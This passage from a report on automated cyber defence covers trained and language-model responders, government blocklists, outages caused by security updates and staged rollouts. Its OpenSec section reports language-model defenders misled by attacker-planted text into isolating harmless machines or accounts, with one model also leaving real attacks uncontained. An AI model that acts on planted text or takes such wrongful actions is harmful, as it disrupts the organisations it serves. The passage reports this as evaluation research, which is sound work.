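All three automated defenders reduced the damage from the focused attacker, but the disruption they caused to the network outweighed that benefit. Against the exploring attacker, only the agent trained with false and missing alerts did better than taking no action. The do-nothing machine in DARPA's 2016 contest did well for much the same reason, since it avoided the disruption that defensive action can cause.

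Human defenders let the focused attacker do more damage than any automated defender did, but they caused far less disruption. Against the exploring attacker, they again caused less disruption, and they kept the damage to 1,806, about the same as the best automated defender. They had only one network to watch and knew an attack was coming, unlike an analyst with hundreds of alerts to sort. Only two or three people faced each attacker, so the averages are imprecise.

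The two trained agents differed only in their practice data. The one trained with false and missing alerts waited in 94 percent of its decisions, compared with 85 percent for the other. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) likewise warns that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to stop attackers in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic. Nyberg and colleagues consider their method far from practical, mainly because it is so sensitive to false alerts. Its responses to false alerts would probably have done considerably less harm if they had expired, as Microsoft's isolations do.

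### Language models as responders

A language model doesn't have to be retrained for each network. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested several models on simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines, where a defender could isolate a machine, plant a decoy or wait. On the largest network, the attacker spread to another machine in 1 percent of steps against Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, and in 18 percent against agents trained for that network. The attacker never disrupted its target server when Llama was defending.

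The difference is striking, but the researchers don't report how many harmless machines each defender isolated. A model that isolated machines at the slightest suspicion could score very well on their measures. They also ran only 20 episodes per setup, all from one random seed.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) counted wrongful actions by four language models. Each model investigated 40 simulated attacks that began with a phishing email, and could isolate machines, block domains or reset accounts. The evidence included text the attacker had planted to provoke a wrong response.

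| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrongful containment | Wrongful share of episodes with containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often contained harmless targets too. Sonnet had the fewest episodes with mistakes, mainly because it contained nothing in more than a third of its episodes, although every attack was real. When it did act, it was about as likely as DeepSeek to make at least one mistake. No model checked trustworthy evidence about a target before more than 54 percent of its actions. Newer models may be more careful, but a test of how well they identify attacks wouldn't show whether they are.

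Language models also struggle with the volume of data. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) found in *BlueSTAR* that when models read raw security logs, precision fell to 3.8 percent, and even the best model couldn't keep up with the incoming data. Their system first condenses the logs into a short list of suspicious signs. Fixed rules respond immediately to known threats, and a language model then looks for attacks that the rules missed. In one test, where the attack's signs were too faint for the rules to detect, the attacker reached all five protected targets when the system used only the rules and none when it also used the language model.

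Speed varies widely between designs. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) took 20 minutes on average to produce a five-action plan, which would use up most of the average breakout time of 29 minutes. A slow planner can still help with recovery after a faster system has contained the attack. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) reports that a small model trained for incident response shortened recovery by up to 22 percent compared with leading general models.

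Fast detection isn't enough either. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model defenders against a language-model attacker on realistic test networks. On a military-style network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. But on a company network, a smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than a leading model, then failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

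### Factories, hospitals and power plants

Operators of factories, hospitals and power plants often forbid security software from automatically isolating computers that control or monitor physical equipment. If software cut off the computer that displays a chemical plant's pressure readings, the reaction would continue, but operators could no longer see the pressure. On a hospital ward, bedside monitors might keep working while the nurses' station stopped receiving their alarms. If isolating a computer shuts down an industrial process, restarting it safely may take hours or days, even though reconnecting the computer takes seconds.

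The layout of many industrial networks makes this caution more practical. Boboila and colleagues explain that organizations usually put physical equipment on a separate network that staff can reach only through a gateway computer. An attacker therefore has to get through the office network first, and software can isolate machines there at much less risk.

Their system responds automatically to attacks on the industrial side and gives them top priority, because a missed response could also cause physical harm. It uses fixed rules for this so that an urgent response never waits for a language model. They tested it on two practice networks with industrial control systems, not in a working plant.

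Some actions are too risky to automate even on an office network. Boboila and colleagues give the example of resetting the main administrator account's password. Services and scheduled tasks across the network may store that password, and nobody can reliably list them all beforehand. Software can block the account from logging in, but a person has to decide when to change the password.

Ransomware is the best argument against leaving all containment to people. Suppose an attacker is encrypting 20 computers a minute at a hospital that has 600. If software stops the spread after 128 seconds, the time isolation took at QNET, the hospital loses about 43 computers. If an analyst takes ten minutes to approve the same action, it loses 200, and if approval takes half an hour, it loses all 600.

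The hospital may not need to isolate any medical equipment to get most of this benefit. If the attacker is spreading the ransomware through one stolen account, software can contain that account and the office computer it came from, and leave the ward's monitors connected. But with Microsoft's method, the enrolled machines do the blocking, and much medical equipment can't run security software. A firewall between the office and the wards could protect that equipment, but it might stop laboratory results from reaching the doctors, so the hospital would need to work out beforehand which connections must stay open.

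## Government programs that block automatically

Companies that sell containment software publish few of its mistakes, but governments have run automatic blocking across many organizations for more than a decade, and their auditors and privacy officers have published part of the record. Most of these programs work from lists of known malicious addresses, domain names and files. Once an entry is on the list, software blocks every match automatically, so any approval applies to the entry rather than to each block.

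### EINSTEIN's three generations

EINSTEIN is a US federal system that monitors traffic between civilian agencies and the internet. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built it in three stages. *Information Security* (2016), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes these stages. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, now runs what remains of EINSTEIN.

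| Generation | First used | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EINSTEIN 1 | 2003 | Records which addresses connect, when and how | Still running |
| EINSTEIN 2 | 2009 | Compares traffic with signatures and alerts analysts to a match | Retired in 2024 |
| EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated | 2013 | Blocks matching traffic automatically | Retired in 2024 |

A *signature* is a recognizable pattern, such as a string of characters from a known virus.

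The third generation started with two kinds of blocking. One quarantined emails whose links or attachments matched a signature. The other, called *sinkholing*, stopped malware already on an agency's computer from connecting to its operator's domain by sending the connection to a safe server instead.

Internet providers did the blocking, but DHS staff chose what to block. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for EINSTEIN 3* (2013), its analysts had to approve every *indicator* (an address, domain, file or other sign of a known or suspected threat) and the countermeasure that went with it. Providers could suggest indicators but couldn't use them until DHS agreed. The analysts assessed how likely each indicator was to match harmless traffic, and countermeasures were tested before use.

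People could review entries this carefully because there were so few. GAO counted 389 blocking indicators in fiscal year 2014. At the time of the audit, only 5 of the 23 agencies required to use EINSTEIN's detection also received its blocking service.

### What the signatures covered

GAO's best-known finding is that EINSTEIN's signatures at least partly covered only 29 of 489 vulnerabilities, or about 6 percent, published in 2014 for five common programs: Adobe Acrobat, Flash, Internet Explorer, Java and Microsoft Office. The share covered ranged from 1.2 percent for one program to 80 percent for another.

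GAO compared lists of signatures with lists of flaws and did not launch any attacks, so its finding doesn't mean that EINSTEIN missed 94 percent of attacks. The finding also applies to the signatures that raised alerts, not the indicators that blocked traffic. Attackers never use most published flaws, so a short list of signatures could still have covered the important ones.

DHS officials replied that EINSTEIN was meant to stop foreign governments' hackers, and that agencies had their own tools for common flaws. GAO had also looked at 12 advanced attack groups or campaigns, and found that the signatures gave reasonable coverage for eight and partial coverage for four. This was much better than the coverage for common flaws, but still incomplete for the system's main purpose. The officials also acknowledged that many agencies' own detection systems probably had more signatures, which raises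 the question of what EINSTEIN added for the more than $1.2 billion DHS had spent on it by then.

The audit also contains a rough measure of accuracy. Five agencies said they had received 56 warnings based on EINSTEIN in fiscal 2014. They called 31 timely and useful, 10 not timely or useful, and 7 false positives. Another 7 had nothing to do with EINSTEIN's detection, and 1 appeared to be a duplicate. Excluding those last eight, about 15 percent of the warnings were false positives. The sample is tiny and the agencies judged the warnings themselves, but that error rate would be far too high for automatic blocking of anything important.

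DHS had no comparable figure for blocking. Its performance measure tracked whether a countermeasure had engaged, so stopping a citizen's letter would count as much as stopping a virus. DHS agreed that the measure was poor and said it was replacing it.

### SolarWinds

In 2020, DHS learned that intruders had hidden a back door in Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organizations use to manage their networks. Nearly 18,000 organizations were potentially exposed, but the intruders broke into a much smaller number, including federal agencies. EINSTEIN did not detect the back door's traffic, because nobody yet had an indicator for it.

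CISA (2021) explained the failure in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden. At two internet providers, EINSTEIN also used machine learning to look for suspicious traffic that signatures would miss, but this component missed the intrusion too. Commercial products that didn't rely on signatures also missed it, which makes it harder to blame the failure on signatures alone.

EINSTEIN 1, the oldest and simplest part of EINSTEIN, helped CISA find more victims. After private companies supplied indicators, CISA searched EINSTEIN 1's stored records for past connections to the intruders' servers. In Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack*, Matt Hartman of CISA says that without the system, some departments might still not have known they were victims.

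CISA agreed with Wyden that a much cruder block, a firewall stopping all outgoing connections from the Orion servers, would have neutralized the malware, and it had seen this happen on some victims' networks. Such a rule works without anyone recognizing the attack, and it causes little disruption on a server that has little reason to contact the internet. CISA thought it impractical to order specific settings like this across the government, because agencies' needs differ.

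### What replaced EINSTEIN

EINSTEIN 2 had been growing less useful for years because it couldn't read encrypted traffic. CISA retired the second and third generations of EINSTEIN in 2024 and now treats EINSTEIN 1 as a baseline, not the main way to detect intruders. Federal News Network's *CISA lays out post-EINSTEIN future* (2023) describes the planned successor, a system for analyzing security data from many sources, for which CISA requested $424.9 million in 2024. Commercial services were to take over other functions, including blocking domains.

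The successor's future is uncertain too. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut its funding by 55 percent, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AFCEA reports that the same proposal gives no money to EINSTEIN's parent program.

### Refusing to look up a name

Before a computer can open a website, it needs the site's numerical address. It gets the address from a *resolver*, a server that looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. A *protective DNS* service is a resolver that first checks the name against a list of malicious domains. If the name is on the list, the resolver returns no address or the address of a harmless server. According to CISA's *PDNS Fact Sheet*, the US service also alerts CISA and the agency whose computer made the request.

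Blocking by domain name works on phones and laptops away from the office, and it doesn't require reading anyone's traffic. But an attacker can avoid it by connecting directly to an IP address or by registering a new domain that isn't on any list. The block also applies to the entire domain, so one malicious file can make a whole website unreachable.

The US service opened to federal civilian agencies in September 2022, and more than 104 had joined by July 2024, according to CISA's *Protective Domain Name System Resolver Service Fact Sheet* (2024). CISA's *Encrypted DNS Implementation Guidance* (2024) says that agencies must use the service for all their outgoing lookups. GovCIO Media's *This CISA Program Blocked Over 1B Threats to Critical Networks* reports that the service handles more than 3 billion lookups a day and that hospitals, schools and local utilities also use it.

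The UK's public-sector service handled more than 237 billion requests in 2020 and blocked nearly 105 million of them, or 0.04 percent, Information Security Buzz reports. The blocked requests were for nearly 160,000 domains, an average of about 650 requests each.

These figures help explain why people approve list entries rather than individual blocks. At ten seconds each, checking 105 million requests would take about 290,000 hours, and every user would have to wait. Checking 160,000 domains for five minutes each would take about 13,000 hours, the work of seven or eight people for a year. A real list would take longer to check, because it also has to include malicious domains that nobody tried to visit.

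Blocked totals are weak evidence of accuracy, however. If 160 of those domains, or one in a thousand, had been harmless and each had received the average number of blocked requests, the service would have wrongly refused about 105,000 requests. A mistake on a popular domain would block far more. Totals can also exaggerate the benefit. An infected laptop that tries to reach the attacker controlling it once a minute adds 1,440 blocks a day, and a newspaper may report each one as a threat.

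Britain has since extended this kind of blocking to the public. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts* describes Share and Defend, which began in May 2024. The National Cyber Security Centre collects harmful domains from security partners, DNS data and reports of sites taken down, then sends them to internet providers, which add them to their own filters. A wrong entry could therefore spread to several providers' filters, and anyone correcting it would have to make sure the correction reached them all.

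### Warnings that machines pass to machines

Automated Indicator Sharing is CISA's system for exchanging cyber threat indicators between the government and companies. A bank that finds a malicious address can submit it in a standard format. The system then distributes it to the other participants, whose security tools can read it automatically. In principle, the bank's report could help protect another participant, such as a hospital, within minutes.

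Participants can also choose to block the indicators automatically, but they have good reasons to hesitate. According to Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain*, federal inspectors general found that the system offered only "one all-inclusive feed." An address in that feed might belong to a criminal's server or to a hosting company that also serves many small businesses. Recipients can't tell which from the address alone, so it is a poor basis for the estimates that the threshold rule requires.

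An earlier review by the DHS inspector general supports this caution. It found that even in 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing, the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats," according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. By contrast, DHS analysts vetted every entry on EINSTEIN 3's list but could cover only a few hundred threats.

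Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 and the number of shared indicators fell by 93 percent, according to SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*, which covers the inspector general's 2024 report. Indicators fell mainly because one federal agency, on which the system had evidently depended heavily, stopped contributing over security concerns. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the inspector general also blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants.

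The legal basis has also become unstable. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing or receiving indicators under its rules, but not over harm they cause by blocking the wrong target. Shortly before the act was due to expire on September 30, 2025, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that CISA had no final plan for running its automated sharing system without the act. The act lapsed, and Congress restored it that November in a temporary spending law, then early in 2026 extended it only to September 30, 2026. A company setting up automatic sharing now should check whether the protections are in force before relying on them.

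### Thirty minutes to block

Italy's Piracy Shield is a copyright system, but it shows what can happen when a government requires fast blocking without prior independent review. Since February 2024, soccer leagues and broadcasters have used it to report domains and IP addresses that carry pirated matches, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. The communications regulator, AGCOM, runs the system but doesn't examine each report before the block takes effect.

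In its first month, the system blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for millions of sites. Many unrelated websites shared that address, so some users in Italy couldn't reach them. On October 19, 2024, the system blocked a domain that Google Drive uses to deliver files, and people across the country couldn't download their documents for hours. Researchers at the University of Twente later identified hundreds of legitimate websites that the blocks had affected.

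The deadline is understandable because a soccer match lasts about two hours, and a block the next morning would be useless. But the broadcaster that reports an address benefits from a fast block, and any mistake harms others who share that address. A broadcaster weighing only its own interests would report an address even if doing so was likely to harm other people.

Security blocking has a milder version of this problem. An agency that blocks a small company's domain protects itself, while the company loses business. But the agency has some reason to correct mistakes, because they can also keep its own staff from reaching sites they need.

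### Getting off the list

A block can become wrong without anyone making a mistake. Suppose an attacker takes over a clinic's booking server on Saturday and uses it to spread malware. A government analyst correctly adds the clinic's domain to a shared blocklist. The clinic cleans the server on Monday, but the entry stays, and employees of every agency that uses the list can't book appointments there.

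When an agency employee tries to reach a blocked website, the US protective DNS service alerts CISA and the agency. It doesn't alert the website's owner, so a clinic whose site is blocked may notice only that fewer patients are booking. To get off the blocklist, the clinic has to work out that a block exists, find out who maintains the list and convince them that its server is clean. An agency employee who complains to the help desk could get the problem fixed sooner, but most people who find a website unavailable just try again later.

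EINSTEIN 3 had a similar gap. DHS acknowledged that the system might interrupt a person's message to an agency without telling them. DHS periodically reviewed indicators to remove those no longer relevant. Staff could also release wrongly quarantined email, but quarantined email was to be kept for no more than 30 days. People could ask DHS to correct personal information under general records laws, but this was little help if they didn't know an email had disappeared. DHS offered no further procedure, saying that the system filed its data by security event rather than by person.

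Corrections also depend on users reporting errors. Of the 56 warnings in GAO's sample, DHS asked for feedback on 36 and received it on 15. Agencies volunteered comments on another 10. DHS thus received comments on fewer than half of the warnings, even though the recipients were government security teams with a direct interest in better ones. A wrongly blocked small business would find it much harder to be heard.

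Piracy Shield gave owners five days to file a complaint, which is a short time for someone who hasn't been told about the block. The complaint window also doesn't help owners who need their website back online the same day.

Some remedies would take little effort. Entries could expire unless someone renews them, as Microsoft's isolations do. The harmless server that answers a blocked request could show who blocked the site and how to appeal, although browsers often display a security warning instead when the site uses encryption. List makers could notify a domain's owner when they add the domain, unless this would warn a criminal. Publishing the number of successful appeals each year would give the public a minimum count of wrongful blocks.

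### How far the lesson carries to AI

These programs mostly match traffic against lists, so their record can't show how accurately an AI system would judge an unfamiliar attack. The one machine-learning component in EINSTEIN's record missed SolarWinds, but it was a limited tool from years ago, and SolarWinds was a single, unusually well-hidden intrusion.

AI could improve the lists. A model could recheck all 160,000 domains every night and propose removing the clinic's domain on Monday evening. It could also add the context that Automated Indicator Sharing lacked, for example by noting that a thousand other websites share an address. People would then need to review only the doubtful cases.

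Letting AI add entries without approval is riskier, because each entry can apply to every organization that uses the list. A model that wrongly lists a file-sharing service could block it for 104 agencies at once. Italy's 30-minute rule led to this kind of error even when people chose the entries. A new entry could apply to only a few organizations at first, or expire within an hour unless a person confirms it. Either limit would still allow a response to a fast attack with most of the speed intact.

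Mistakes may also be harder to correct if AI makes each decision afresh. When a list is wrong, someone can delete the entry, and the blocking stops everywhere. If a model blocks connections to the clinic because the traffic looks suspicious, there may be no entry to delete, and the model could block them again the next day. An organization using such a model would need a list of exceptions that the model can't override, and someone with the authority to add the clinic to it.

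## Outages caused by defensive changes

A wrong blocklist entry cuts people off from one site or address, but a faulty change to security software can stop every machine that receives it. In the best-documented cases, people wrote the faulty change and software delivered it widely before anyone noticed the fault.

### McAfee and the missing system file

On April 21, 2010, McAfee sent its antivirus customers a daily update of virus definitions. One new definition, meant to catch a virus called Wecorl, also matched svchost.exe, a file that runs many of Windows' basic services. On many computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the antivirus program removed the file. The computers lost their network connections, and many restarted over and over.

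McAfee withdrew the update after about four hours. It couldn't send a repair to computers without a network connection, so technicians had to visit them one at a time. The company said the fault had affected less than 0.5% of its business customers, but one customer could have thousands of computers. The University of Michigan's medical school reported that 8,000 of its 25,000 computers had crashed. Some Rhode Island hospitals postponed elective surgery. Nobody has published a reliable total cost.

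McAfee admitted to customers that its staff had skipped the usual peer review of the definition and underestimated its risk. It also had no test machine running Service Pack 3 with the current version of its business antivirus program.

The McAfee outage is the strongest argument for adding another approval, since a reviewer might well have questioned a definition aimed at a core Windows file. But McAfee already required a review, which staff skipped, and they could have skipped a second one too. Testing on a single ordinary office computer would probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

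On thousands of computers in the same morning, McAfee's software quarantined a file that the whole computer needed, whereas quarantining a file usually stops only one program.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's endpoint software, Falcon, gets two kinds of updates. New versions of the program arrive occasionally, and in 2024 customers could choose to run an older one. Small content files that define what the program looks for arrive much more often, and customers could not delay those.

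CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published in August 2024, traces the fault to a program version from February of that year. That version could detect attacks that misuse *named pipes*, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The rules for detecting these attacks had 21 fields to compare with activity on the machine, but the program supplied only 20 values.

Nobody noticed the missing value for months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts anything, so the program never needed the value. On July 19, CrowdStrike released a rule that did check the 21st field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list into memory it wasn't supposed to use, and crashed. Falcon runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed with it. Falcon also loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again at each restart.

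CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. That was less than 1 percent of the total, but it included many machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

Withdrawing the file didn't help machines that were already crashing. Someone usually had to start each one in a limited mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find a recovery key. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million machines would take one technician more than a thousand years of full-time work. About 99 percent of Falcon installations on Windows were back online after ten days.

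CrowdStrike's staff wrote the rule, and it passed an automatic checker. The company had built the checker on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. It had tested this type of rule in March and released several without trouble, so it trusted the checker and didn't try the new rule on a real machine first.

Another approver would probably not have caught the fault. The rule looked ordinary, and the approver would have had to know that separate code, written months earlier, supplied one value too few. Loading the rule on a single Windows computer would have revealed the fault by crashing that computer.

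### Cloudflare's two firewall outages

Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began with an urgent attempt to protect customers from attackers who were already exploiting the React2Shell flaw. Cloudflare's web application firewall read only the first 128 kilobytes of each request, and staff wanted to raise that limit to one megabyte to catch more attacks.

Cloudflare released this change gradually. During the rollout, staff found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so staff turned it off with a second change, using a different system that sends settings to Cloudflare's whole network within seconds.

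On Cloudflare's older servers, the second change exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. The servers correctly skipped the rule that staff had turned off, but then tried to read its result. Because there was none, they returned an error page instead of the website. This affected customers who were on the older servers and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules, a group that accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. The outage lasted about 25 minutes, until staff reversed the change.

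A second approver would probably have agreed to a colleague's request to turn off an internal tool that no customer used. The useful objection would have been to the release method, since Cloudflare's gradual release system would probably have revealed the errors on a few servers.

Human approval did not prevent an earlier Cloudflare outage, in July 2019. An engineer had written a firewall rule to catch a common kind of web attack. According to the company's report, a colleague approved the code, the automatic tests passed, and the rule went out worldwide. The rule contained a text pattern so inefficient that checking requests against it used up the servers' processing power. Traffic through Cloudflare fell by as much as 82 percent during the 27-minute outage.

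The 2019 rule was running in the log-only mode that OWASP recommends, but the servers still had to evaluate it.

### Three different causes

These outages had different causes, although people often cite them as evidence against autonomous defense. Software can make a wrong decision, such as treating a harmless file as a virus. People can write or approve a faulty change. A company can also release a change to every machine at once, so that a small fault causes a large outage.

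| Outage | Wrong decision by software | Faulty change by people | Released everywhere at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | Yes, it judged a system file to be a virus | Yes, without the usual review | Yes |
| Cloudflare, 2019 | No | Yes, after a colleague's approval | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Only the checker, which passed a bad rule | Yes | Yes |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only McAfee's software misjudged a threat, because people had given it a bad definition. The four cases therefore provide little evidence about how often an AI system would choose the wrong target. They are much better evidence against releasing changes everywhere at once, whether a person or an AI wrote them. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have since changed how they release such updates.

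Requiring approval for each action on each machine could still have helped in McAfee's case. The first few people to approve the removal of svchost.exe would have lost the use of their computers, and an alert help desk could have warned everyone else. The delay would have worked like an unplanned staged rollout. Throughout the year, though, the same requirement would also have left real viruses running while people decided whether to remove them.

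AI could make outages from faulty changes more common if it writes many more changes than people can test, but it could also help prevent them. For example, a program that compared the number of fields in CrowdStrike's rules with the number of values its code supplied would have found the mismatch in February 2024.

### November 2026

A series of large outages hit the United States in November 2026, and many people suspected attacks by AI. Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, thinks organizations are causing much of the disruption themselves as they hurry to "patch, update, harden and change the configurations" of their systems before AI-driven attacks get worse (Alspach, 2026, *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks May Be*). He conceded that this might not explain every outage.

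If Levy is right, fast patching already does a lot of harm. Former security officials similarly warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can raise the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). But their warning is general, and the stated causes of the two biggest outages don't fit Levy's explanation well.

A Microsoft 365 outage began at 16:20 UTC on November 12, 2026, and lasted almost 24 hours (365Fanatic, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, 2026). Most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, couldn't reach their mailboxes. Within about an hour, people had reported problems in 74 countries and territories (Spiker, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, 2026). Microsoft found no evidence of an attack.

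Microsoft traced the failure to a July update of its gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to services such as email. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes the company's preliminary report, which describes the update as a fix for "a previous issue" and doesn't call it a security fix. Microsoft rolled the update out over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

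The update contained a defect that appeared only under certain kinds of heavy load. Many processes then tried to use the same locked resource at once and held one another up until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had mostly tested weaker ones. Microsoft's Charles Lamanna said its laboratory traffic was also unlike real traffic, according to Bloomberg's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026).

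Three ordinary events triggered the outage. About 15 hours earlier, a problem with Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, had moved its traffic onto the gateways that also carried email. Nearly 14 percent of gateway capacity was out of service. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Microsoft's automatic defenses against server failure made the outage worse. When a server stopped responding, the network sent its users to healthy servers. This normally keeps a service running, but the extra load caused those servers to fail too. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped. If total traffic stays the same, losing 80 percent of servers gives each remaining one five times its usual load. Servers that engineers restarted therefore failed again almost immediately.

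Microsoft's engineers couldn't simply undo the July fix because it was months old. They spent roughly 15 hours building and installing an update that restored the earlier behavior, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). The staged rollout hadn't exposed the defect because the load that triggered it didn't occur during that period. Another approver in July would have seen good test results and probably approved the fix too.

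Levy could be partly right about this outage in one respect. In its preliminary report, Microsoft blamed the missing 14 percent of capacity on an unrelated issue from the day before, but in the final report of November 20, Microsoft (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance, which can include security patching. But Microsoft also says the three conditions together were within normal limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

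On November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country for several hours. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that FAA head Bryan Bedford explained the cause to a House subcommittee on December 1. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install new communications equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. When the technician tried again on November 13, a fault in a fiber-optic line kept the router from being set up properly.

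Bedford said the technician forced the change through anyway, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line and shut down the network. L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent upgrade from copper to fiber had made worse. The two accounts differ over how much was the technician's fault, but both describe a project to modernize old equipment, and neither mentions a security patch.

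Another approval might have helped with the installation. The first attempt had failed, and a supervisor could have insisted on finding out why before letting anyone force the second. That required no special knowledge of the code, whereas catching CrowdStrike's fault would have.

United Airlines, Chase and Apple also had outages soon afterward. Levy's explanation could fit any of them, but it remains a guess until the company gives a cause that involves security work. Levy also mentions an actual attack, in which intruders compromised a content delivery service run by the software company Optimizely and affected an estimated 180 organizations.

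Dataminr's *Understanding Recent Outages and Evaluating Proper Responses* (2026) attributes the month's failures to system strain and maintenance problems. That explanation fits the Microsoft outage better than Levy's does. Dataminr sells alerts about such events, and Sophos sells a service that monitors customers' networks for attacks, so both companies have a commercial interest in how customers interpret the outages.

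The two largest outages of November 2026 are weak evidence that the rush to prepare for AI attacks is already causing widespread harm. Hurried patching can break things, as Cloudflare's 2025 outage shows, and Levy may still be right about the many smaller outages that never get a public explanation.

### What outages and attacks have cost

The best-known estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage comes from Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages. It put direct losses at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Health care lost the most, about $1.9 billion. Delta Air Lines said it lost about $500 million and later sued CrowdStrike.

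Several attacks that used flaws with an available patch have cost billions as well. All three in the table took place in 2017.

| Event | Estimated loss | What the estimate covers | Patch available beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of large US companies | Not applicable |
| NotPetya, destructive malware | $10 billion | Worldwide damage, by a White House estimate | About three months |
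| WannaCry, a ransomware worm | Up to $4 billion | Worldwide losses, by a risk-modeling company's estimate | About two months |
| Equifax data breach | About $1.4 billion | The company's own costs by 2019 | About two months |

The loss estimates for the outage and the attacks are similar in size but cover different things. The CrowdStrike figure leaves out small businesses and everyone outside the United States, so worldwide losses were probably much higher. The Equifax figure leaves out the time that some of the 147 million affected people spent dealing with the theft of their data.

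It is also hard to say how much of an attack's cost a patch would have prevented. NotPetya used stolen passwords as well as the unpatched flaw, so it could spread to patched machines too. It first got into many companies through a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software, which those companies had installed promptly.

Financial estimates leave out some harm. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, reports that warnings about chlorine didn't get through at a German theme park hotel during the Microsoft outage, and 15 guests were injured. WannaCry led British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The government estimated the health service's loss at £92 million, based on lost work and computer repairs, but that figure largely leaves out how the delays affected patients.

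Outages caused by defensive changes are easier to see than the attacks those changes prevent. The CrowdStrike rule that crashed 8.5 million machines is well known, but nobody can count the intrusions that the company's other rules stopped, or the ones that would have succeeded if each rule had arrived a day later. Adding up well-known outages and breaches therefore can't show whether defenders should move faster or slower.

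Whether to delay an update depends on what the delay would cost and what it would prevent. Suppose a security company releases 1,000 content updates a year, and once every ten years one of them causes a $10 billion outage. That is one outage per 10,000 releases, or an average of $1 million per release. If an hour of testing on real machines would prevent nine in ten of these outages, it would save an average of $900,000 per release. The test is worthwhile unless the extra hour lets attackers do more than $900,000 of damage across all the company's customers.

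An hour's delay probably costs less than that for most routine updates, but it could cost far more for a rule against ransomware that is already spreading. Whether the test is worth the delay also depends heavily on how rare the disasters are. If one happens every 50 years instead of every ten, the test saves only $180,000 per release, and a single outage on the scale of CrowdStrike's is too little evidence to tell which rate is more accurate.

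## Staged rollout and limits on how far a bad change can spread

A staged rollout would probably have stopped the faulty McAfee and CrowdStrike updates after each had done a small fraction of its damage.

### From canaries to everyone

Suppose a company with 100,000 computers wants to install a patch.

1. The company picks 1,000 machines as canaries, including some of every kind it owns.
2. Its rollout software installs the patch on the canaries and waits, for minutes or days depending on the urgency.
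3. The software counts crashes, failed logins and slow responses on the canaries and on machines without the patch. A network fault would affect both groups, so a difference between them points to the patch.
4. If the canaries look healthy, the software patches 9,000 more machines, then 40,000, then the last 50,000, repeating the checks each time.
5. If crashes or another measure pass a limit that staff set beforehand, the software stops the rollout.
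6. The software or a technician returns the affected machines to the previous version.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes how the company releases its own software in stages. Each team decides in advance which measurements indicate failure and how fast to proceed. A new version goes to employees first, then to free customers, then to a growing share of everyone else. The system can already roll back a release without human intervention.

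Rolling back a security patch brings back the vulnerability after attackers have had a chance to study the fix. A company then needs a filter rule or another mitigation until it has a corrected patch. Sometimes rollback doesn't work at all. If a patch converts a clinic's appointments to a new format, the old program may be unable to read them.

### What 300 canaries can catch

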